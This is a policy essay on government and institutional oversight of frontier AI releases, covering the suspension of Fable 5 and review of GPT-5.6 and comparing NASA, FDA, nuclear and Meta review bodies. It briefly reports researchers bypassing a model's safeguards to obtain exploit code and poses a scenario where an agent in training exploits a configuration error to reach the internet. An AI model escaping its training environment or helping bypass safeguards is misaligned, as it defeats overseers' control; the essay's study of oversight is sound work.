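Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cyber work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access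 to Fable 5* (2026), the directive contained no details of the security concern.

The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that an American official confirmed that Commerce had issued the directive. Press reports attributed it to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

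The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the suspension was a false refusal. But this account comes from the company whose model was suspended, and the government has never published its own.

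On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

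Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had addressed the department's concerns. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case about how to avoid the same treatment.

### A request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and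 wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that the first list had 20 partners.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the limit voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company could probably have refused without breaking any law, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because it had just seen the government remove a competitor's model in one evening.

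Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. This is a fair account of the executive order, though it poorly describes the previous two weeks. Because the White House denied giving permission, no official would have admitted to approving GPT-5.6 if it had caused a disaster.

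### Licensing without rules

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staff member, argues that the voluntary scheme was really compulsory licensing with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. Its opening disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views suggests that the writer has a tie to the company. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, since both models were public by 9 July and the scheme was not complete until August, but the requirements were no clearer after the releases.

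He also doubted that the administration had the expertise to write a good standard. Senior officials had hired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dismissed him within days. Much of the remaining staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for part of the spring. The centre has since changed its name to include "Super Intelligence". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the centre's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

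The administration finished its framework by the August deadline and kept it private. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to The Next Web. Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

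Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train a model to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, points out that keeping tests secret does not require keeping thresholds secret. For decades, export rules have stated openly which lengths of encryption key need a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She also wants the government to publish a maximum review period, the criteria for early access and a way to appeal. Roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them.

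Trump's AI framework covers only closed models, according to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This seems backwards, because the government could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening but could not do the same with published weights. Still, leaving out open models may do little harm while the most capable models remain closed.

### The case for acting in June

Several of these critics accept that governments should be able to intervene. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Hyperdimensional essay treats the security concerns as serious. Anthropic protested the order it received, but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

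*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the companies' own promises are not enough. It contends that over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this.

Officials also had a good reason to act quickly. If Amazon's method had given every Fable 5 user Mythos-level hacking ability, attackers could have exploited it during any delay. An official who reads such a report on a Friday could reasonably suspend the model and investigate over the weekend. But Anthropic says that by the evening of the directive it had confirmed that other models could do the same things. Government testers could have repeated that comparison within days. Unless officials had evidence they have not disclosed, the first three days of the suspension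 are much easier to defend than the other fifteen.

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers with a published legal basis. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

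The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

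Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the model stays on the market unless the Commission vetoes it afterwards. The Commission also cannot easily act against a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, because the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used any of these powers against a frontier developer.

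### Proposals for the final decision

American proposals differ mainly in who would make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from August, would let officials halt a model for a few days, after which they would have to persuade a court. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to prior licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms.

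| | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's emergency orders | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The developer, by submitting a model to CAISI | Senior officials in named offices | The developer, by submitting a model to the NSA |
| What is at stake | Public release | Development, internal deployment and release | First release, or release after a substantial change |
| Standard | Evaluation methods that CAISI has still to develop | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Regulations that the Commerce Department would write |
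| Time limit | A legal deadline of unspecified length | 72 hours, unless officials go to court | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| If the government is late | The developer may release | The order lapses | The developer may release |
| Appeal | None needed, as CAISI cannot refuse | The ordinary appeal courts | None that MeriTalk mentions |
| Who decides in the end | The developer | The courts | Generally the NSA |

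OpenAI's plan would make developers publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. That could embarrass a reckless company, but it would not stop the developer in the earlier example, which was willing to accept a 5% risk. In a commentary on the plan, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that the requirement would be weak if CAISI were understaffed, because a developer could release any model that CAISI failed to evaluate in time. She also warns against the plan's proposal to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI had working methods, developers would for a while face neither state nor federal rules on those risks.

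Under ARI's plan, the order against Fable 5 would have lapsed at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June unless officials had gone to court. They would have had to give a judge evidence of severe harm, and Anthropic could presumably have responded with its tests of weaker models. This is much better than a private letter. Still, a weak case might succeed, because American courts often take "substantial evidence" to mean only enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The order would also stay in force while the court considered the case, though only for a fixed period.

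Of the three, only ARI's plan would let the government halt development and internal use, so only it could apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Officials would still need to learn of the danger in time, and the plan would require developers to report safety incidents promptly.

The American AI Security Act is weaker than a true licence because a developer can release a model without approval if the NSA misses its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore hold up no models under the bill, whereas it would hold up every model under a true licence. The better default probably depends on whether the company can reverse the release. If the NSA misses its deadline, a model on the developer's own computers could go ahead, since the government could still withdraw it, but the developer should wait to publish weights.

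Anthropic has proposed a testing system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. Khan notes that Anthropic published the plan on 10 June, two days before the government reversed one of the company's deployments without any such system. Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the proposals in Congress had become law by late November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but that the form this will take is unclear.

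### Political use and capture

The order to Anthropic immediately raised suspicions of a grudge, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting it. OpenAI soon faced limits on GPT-5.6, a similar model, which is some evidence against this. But the government made a request to OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order, and without published reasons outsiders cannot tell whether the difference had anything to do with safety.

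A government veto can do more good than harm even if officials sometimes abuse it for political reasons. Suppose, as before, that 5% of models are unsafe, that a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, and that the developer and the government each err 12.6% of the time, independently. Officials could then block more than two-thirds of the models that passed both reviews, purely for political reasons, before society would be better off leaving the decision to the developer. If a false approval is only 25 times as bad, that share falls to about 5%. People who disagree about a government veto may therefore disagree more about how bad an AI disaster would be than about how honest officials are.

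This calculation leaves out what officials might demand in return for consent. A government that can switch off a company's main product could press it to drop a lawsuit, favour a political ally or help with surveillance. The company might comply without telling anyone, and the public would see only the approval. The Hyperdimensional essay raises a related danger, that restricting access concentrates the most powerful models among organisations that are already powerful, including the government.

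Capture would cause the opposite problem, a veto that officials never use against the companies they know best. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Khan observes that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company before it. For the large developers, a fully captured veto would be much like no veto, except that the public might trust their models more. Smaller competitors could be worse off, because they would have to meet requirements the large companies had helped write.

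A government veto seems worth having for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, provided that the standard is public, applies to every developer and has to survive a court's scrutiny within days. A civilian regulator that neither buys the models nor promotes the industry would be better suited than the NSA to make the final decision, with the NSA as its adviser. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June under which national security agencies are to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA would thus be testing models that it may also want to use, and its interest in a powerful hacking tool differs from the public's.

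## Evidence from other fields that use boards, vetoes and independent reviewers

AI developers have had outside evaluators, safety committees and government vetoes for only a few years. Spaceflight, medicine and nuclear power have used similar arrangements for decades, and investigators have publicly examined in detail some that failed badly.

### The launch of Challenger

By 1986 NASA had four levels of approval for a space shuttle launch. Contractors certified their own parts in writing, two more levels of managers reviewed the certificates, and senior officials held a final Flight Readiness Review. NASA followed this procedure for Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

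The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. Since 1982 NASA had classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after damage on an earlier flight, NASA put a constraint on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials in charge of the two highest reviews knew nothing about the constraint or the waivers. The reviews produced several inches of paperwork with no mention of the O-rings. Another layer of approval would have made no difference, because its reviewers would have read the same paperwork.

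On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, learned that the forecast for lift-off was about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings that sealed the booster joints had never flown colder than 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past them on that flight. The engineers advised NASA by telephone that night not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it, so Thiokol had a veto in practice.

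Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted 30. Two engineers kept objecting. A senior vice president then asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation against launching without polling the engineers. One of the NASA managers on the call had discussed Thiokol's concerns with his centre's director but chose not to pass them on to the officials in charge of the two highest reviews. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts.

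Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. He was used to having to prove that the boosters were ready, but that night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. The evidence was too weak to prove either, so the decision depended on which one had to be proved.

An AI developer could easily repeat this. A safety team's objection protects nobody if the team's manager can withdraw it to please someone else, so the veto should belong to a person who is not responsible for sales or deadlines. Anyone who objects also needs a way to reach the people making the final decision. The engineers' rule, which was to stay within the range of conditions in which the shuttle had already flown, is much harder to apply to AI. A new frontier model is meant to go beyond its predecessors, so the same rule would forbid nearly all of them.

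### NASA's technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A 1.67-pound piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA but found one that depended on the shuttle programme for its money and had little influence over it, according to the Board's *Recommendations* and the chapter of its report on organisational causes.

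The board proposed an independent technical authority to set engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each launch was ready. Only this authority could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as telling reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under these rules, the manager of the booster project could not have waived the constraint on his own rockets.

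NASA first gave this authority to individual experts. The chief engineer issued each expert a warrant for one system, such as propulsion, or one branch of engineering. The experts were funded from a central pool and did not report to the managers whose work they judged. On matters of human safety, their authority equaled the managers', and headquarters settled any disagreement between them. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports private complaints about how long the experts' evaluations took, although the head of the shuttle's mission management team welcomed them.

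This version lasted little more than a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments. These departments had a separate chain of command from the programme managers, and the two chains met only at the administrator. NASA eventually had three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present them as carrying out the board's recommendation, but this slightly overstates the match, because the board wanted a body with no other job and NASA gave the power to departments that also did engineering work for the programmes.

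The new system faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. About 20 officials voted, according to Kestenbaum (2006), or about 25, according to the Sun Journal. Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two dissenters did not appeal, because they thought the foam endangered the shuttle but not its crew, who could shelter in the space station until a rescue (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that O'Connor voted no partly to make sure that Griffin made the decision himself.

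A "no" in this system sent the decision to a higher level but did not block it. This was a great improvement on 1986, when the officials who made the final decision never heard the objection. But Griffin, who now made that decision, was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he gave that as a reason for accepting the risk. NASA had separated safety from the schedule, as the board wanted, at every level except his.

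Discovery flew safely, which shows very little about whether Griffin was right. NASA's engineers had rated catastrophic damage from the foam as probable over about 100 flights. If "probable" meant an even chance, the risk was 0.7% on one flight and about 11% over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned. An official who approves one flight at a time sees only the smaller figure. A developer that releases a new model every few months could make the same mistake, so its overseers should sometimes consider the combined risk of a year's releases.

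A more recent case is less encouraging. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters, and for a time full control, as it brought two astronauts to the space station. NASA later decided the capsule was not safe enough to take them home. Its investigators found that managers' wish to keep two companies able to carry crews had influenced their view of the risk. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that witnesses described ignored dissent and colleagues berating safety engineers on muted microphones. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds". Neither account blames the technical authorities, but two decades of formal independence had not protected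 dissenters from this treatment. According to NASA, the agency's outside safety panel still counted technical authority among its biggest challenges in the panel's report for 2025.

AI developers should copy this design's power over waivers first. Someone not responsible for meeting a launch date would have to agree before a team cut short a required test, raised a threshold or classed an incident as minor. This needs written requirements precise enough that people notice departures from them, but safety frameworks often leave such matters to judgement. AI developers could also lose customers to competitors when they delay a release, a pressure NASA did not face when it delayed a shuttle.

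### Drug committees that only advise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. It often first consults a committee of outside experts, who vote in public, but it is free to disagree with them. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied all 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which such committees voted on drugs and other medical products. The agency departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

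The FDA therefore overruled a warning at only about 5.5% of the meetings, or roughly 21 times in eight years. It must have overruled a larger share of the warnings themselves, since many committees gave favourable advice. Even so, the FDA mostly errs towards caution and seems to take its advisers seriously.

An AI developer with an advisory committee probably would not behave the same way. The FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales and gets much of the blame if the drug hurts people. A developer has more incentive to go ahead, so when it departed from its committee's advice, it would probably be less cautious than the committee recommended.

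Even the FDA sometimes goes against a nearly unanimous warning from its advisers. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped its two main trials early because they seemed likely to fail, and a later analysis found a benefit in one but not the other. The FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

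The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through a different pathway. It reasoned that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had never asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned in protest, which embarrassed the agency but did not reverse the approval.

Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, did more to restrict aducanumab than ten expert votes had. Its power was modest, but it makes its own decisions about what to pay for. In 2022 it limited coverage of the drug largely to patients in clinical trials, so few people could get it. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, saying its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

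Large customers and insurers could play a similar role for AI models by refusing to buy or cover a model that an independent committee had rejected. But they could not undo a release of the weights, and they would have little influence over a model that the company used only internally. Public votes would be easier to copy, as would a rule that a developer must return to the committee if it changes its argument after a vote. Evidence of the same quality would be harder to get. Even Biogen's troubled trials compared patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, while tests of an AI model rarely measure the harm that people worry about so directly.

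### Experiments with imaginary central banks

Many central banks have moved from a single governor's decision to a committee vote. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested the change in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), using Princeton students. In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. At an unannounced point, the mix changed to either 70% red or 70% blue. The students had to work out which color had become more common, and they lost points for waiting. In the other experiment, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and had to spot a lasting change among random ups and downs.

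The students played some rounds alone and others in groups of five, which decided sometimes by majority and sometimes unanimously. In both experiments, the groups made better decisions on average. They were also no slower, contrary to what Blinder and Morgan had expected, and requiring unanimity did not slow them. In a second study, from 2008, groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one. OpenAI lets the chair of its Safety Advisory Group settle disagreements, but these results give no evidence that this improves the group's judgement.

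"Slower" here meant that a group needed more data before it acted, such as more draws from the urn, not that it spent more minutes in discussion. This suggests that a safety committee need not wait for many more test results than one executive would. The experiments did not address how quickly busy directors can meet.

The result about unanimity is also easy to apply too broadly. All the students saw the same data and earned points for the same result, so nobody had a reason to hold out. If one committee member owns shares in the company and another does not, a unanimity rule lets either of them block the decision, and agreement could take much longer. Groups also do worse when their members begin with different facts, as in the hidden-information experiments described earlier. Finally, the simulated central bankers could change the interest rate again in the next period, but a developer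 cannot take back model weights it has published.

### Inspectors and peers at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They are government employees with free access to the plant, and the agency moves them on after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Plant owners fund most of the agency's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors or stop paying when they dislike a finding. If the inspectors find a serious enough problem, the agency can order the plant to shut down.

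The industry created the other reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that competing companies agreed to this because they believed another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

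The peer reviewers and the regulator complement each other. An engineer may admit a weakness to a colleague from another plant that she would hide from someone who could fine her employer. The colleague can explain how his own plant fixed it, but he can't make her company act on his advice. Because the regulator can force the company to act, the company has good reason to deal with the peers' criticism first.

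Both missed the danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection sooner, but the agency accepted a later date. Its inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely out of concern about the company's costs. The company later admitted that employees had given the agency false information about earlier inspections. Extra reviewers add little if they rely on the same false reports, which is a version of the redundancy problem Sagan described for guards.

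Embedded evaluators at AI developers have no such regulator to back them, and a peer institute for AI without one would probably have the same problem INPO had at Peach Bottom before 1987. It would also be harder to run than INPO, because most electricity companies served separate regions and lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Containment and security look like the best place to begin, because a developer gains little by keeping a better way of isolating its agents secret and could be hurt by rules imposed after a rival's accident.

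### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest precedent from another technology company. Meta announced it in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and funded it through a trust whose money the company cannot take back. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations.

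*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two serving board members and published in July, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part. The board itself produced that percentage, and the figure would be more useful if it separated full adoption from partial. A company can also accept three-quarters of the advice it receives while rejecting the most burdensome quarter. Still, few advisory bodies have had more than 200 recommendations at least partly carried out by a company of this size.

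Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. These bodies should have irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and fixed, staggered terms that the company can end early only for good cause. The company should have to respond publicly to advice as well as to binding decisions. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its short terms and its secrecy. They have an interest in presenting their own institution as a model, though they admit that it is far from perfect. Their points about funding and tenure are still sound. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, for example, suggests that who pays an auditor matters a great deal.

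Meta gave up limited power by agreeing to binding rulings on individual posts, because it kept control of policy, where the larger decisions are made. If the board wrongly restores a post, the damage is usually small and Meta can continue its business. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

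A single release can be an AI developer's largest decision of the year, so a board with binding power over releases would be far stronger than Meta's Oversight Board, and a developer would be much more reluctant to create one. The number of cases would be manageable, because Meta's board has issued about three decisions a month since its first rulings in January 2021, which would cover every major release at several developers. Speed might be an obstacle, because that board's ordinary cases can take about three months. Members would also need more technical knowledge than judging posts requires, because they would have to understand test results that even specialists dispute.

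### Fifty older mechanisms

The cases so far suggest that only parts of the designs from other fields carry over. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., October 2026) lists 50 older ways of checking power, from football referees and juries to bank capital rules. It concludes that almost every one began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for others, and infers that a single AI developer could start now by publishing who inside it can say no.

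The list is entertaining and often apt, but it cannot support that conclusion. The appendix labels each mechanism by the question or proposal it illustrates, but doesn't record who started it, whether they acted alone or how it grew. Readers therefore cannot check the claim against the data. Several entries also fit the claim badly. The treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites needed two parties from the start, and a committee of many countries wrote the rules on bank capital. Another entry, the Boeing 737 MAX, is a failure of oversight rather than a mechanism.

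The larger problem is that the paper picked its cases to illustrate principles and ranked them by how familiar they would be to a general reader, and familiar mechanisms are mostly the ones that survived. If 500 companies or guilds had each adopted a rule on its own and 450 of those rules had soon disappeared, a list of the 50 survivors would look just like the paper's list. The paper does include some failures, such as Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 although its supervisor had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years. But it doesn't count the small early efforts that failed.

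Such examples can easily mislead, including one of the paper's best. In 1983 the Catholic Church weakened the office of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against proposed saints, and canonisations then rose sharply. The paper presents this as a sign of what happens when nobody can say no. But the same reforms also reduced the number of miracles required, and John Paul II wanted more saints, so weakening the office may explain only part of the rise.

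Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the examples "purely illustrative" and deny that they are evidence that a design will transfer to AI, though this is hard to reconcile with the emphasis the paper's abstract puts on the coding. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The historical examples do not justify their proposal, but it may still be a good one, because publishing who can stop a release would be a small burden for a developer and would answer questions that outsiders cannot answer now.

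The same problem affects the accidents in this comparison. Investigators studied the Challenger decision in detail because the shuttle was lost. Nobody held a public inquiry into launches that were safe after managers overruled an engineer, or after an objection led to a repair. Accidents can therefore show how a safeguard fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross avoided this problem by including every vote over eight years, whatever happened afterwards. A comparable study of AI would need each developer to record every objection to a training run or release, who raised it, what the decision-makers did and how the model later behaved, even when nothing went wrong.

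## The main designs compared on one training run and one release

Two oversight designs that look similar in writing can still lead to different decisions on the same evidence. This section compares the designs on two invented decisions, one about a training run and one about a release, at a developer whose board has a seven-member safety committee.

The developer has paused its largest reinforcement learning run because an agent in training found a configuration error and reached the internet. The case resembles OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which The Straits Times reported. The developer's engineers have repaired 40 weaknesses. Outside evaluators have retested 30 of the repairs, and all 30 held. They need two more weeks to retest the other 10. Managers want to resume the run on Friday. Four committee members agree, and three would rather wait.

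Even after thirty successes in a row, someone who began with no idea how reliable the repairs were should still see about a one in four chance that at least one of the other ten will fail. (Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that all ten hold at 31/41, or 76%.) A failed repair might not lead to another escape, so sensible people could vote either way.

The same developer has also finished a model that reached the highest cyber-risk level in its safety framework. Managers want to sell access to the public while running the model on the company's own computers, with filters that refuse dangerous requests. Outside assessors found a way past the filters. The company has blocked that method, and the assessors want three more weeks to look for variants of it. Five committee members would release the model now, and two would not.

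### Five ways to decide

Suppose the committee decides by simple majority. Managers send a briefing on Monday, members question the engineers on Wednesday and the committee votes on Thursday. The vote to resume the run passes four to three, and the vote to put the model on sale passes five to two. This is quick, but one member's vote decided whether the run resumed, and managers wrote the briefing. If the managers had left out the ten untested repairs, the vote might have been unanimous.

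If the committee instead needs five votes to approve anything, the run stays paused because the members already disagreed about it. The model still goes on sale because most of them found the same briefing convincing. Managers can bring the run back in two weeks with all 40 retests, which would probably win over at least one of the three opponents.

The supermajority should apply only to starting a run. If the committee also needed five votes to stop one, three members could keep a dangerous run going. Restarting a paused run should count as starting, or managers could avoid the higher threshold by describing the restart as routine work on an existing run. Hastings-Woodhouse, in her design for a government AI project, would require a supermajority to resume training after a pause and a simple majority for less risky, reversible decisions, such as changing what technical teams must report.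 That division is mostly sensible, but rules about evidence should have the same threshold as the decisions that depend on them. Otherwise, a bare majority could abolish a report that would have given a minority reason to block the next run.

Joint approval requires a simple majority vote of the committee and the agreement of an independent safety body with its own staff and budget. The body asks for the ten missing retests and will let the run resume in two weeks if the repairs hold. It refuses a public release for now but agrees to immediate access for a few hundred approved security teams while the assessors look for variants.

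Rosenbacke and colleagues describe several ways a company can make such a body ineffective. It can keep the power to hire and dismiss the body's members, widen the exceptions to what they may see, or write the list of decisions they can stop so narrowly that it never matters. For example, if the list covered only "new training runs", the body would have no say over this run, because it is a restart.

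Under a fourth design, the company decides alone but must publish its reasons whenever it overrides outside assessors. The chief executive reads both sides' reports and resumes the run on Friday. She releases the model the same day, with a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessors can publish their disagreement but cannot stop her. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have her put her name to each decision, and they warn that communications staff can easily write an answer nobody can check. She should have to state that ten of the 40 repairs are untested and what result would make her stop the run again, not just write "We take safety seriously."

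Publication can change the decision if it makes the developer expect to bear more of the harm. The developer in the earlier example expected to bear 10% of the harm from a false approval. At a 5% risk, it would refuse only if that share rose above 19%. A published override might raise the share that far by helping victims win in court. This could happen after a cyber attack that investigators can trace to the model, but it is much less likely if nobody can tell which model the attackers used.

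Finally, the company might need a government licence. Dario Amodei proposed in an essay of 30 November 2026 that developers assess risks before each new training run and before internal use. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and the regulator could ban a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios report, adds that Amodei suggested letting the government block training. If an agency took 30 days to review the run and 60 to review the release, it would have the results of the remaining retests and the search for variants before it decided.

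However, if every pause required a licence to restart and the review took 30 days, an engineer who stopped a run for an afternoon could delay it by a month. Engineers would pause less often, or describe their pauses as maintenance. The law should therefore let developers make short precautionary pauses freely and require approval to restart only after a serious incident.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb its fixed costs while start-ups cannot. His objection is reasonable for small custom models, but a licence that covered only the largest runs and most capable models would mostly avoid this problem. Ya Libnan notes, however, that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

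The table sets out the five designs. The times are rough guesses.

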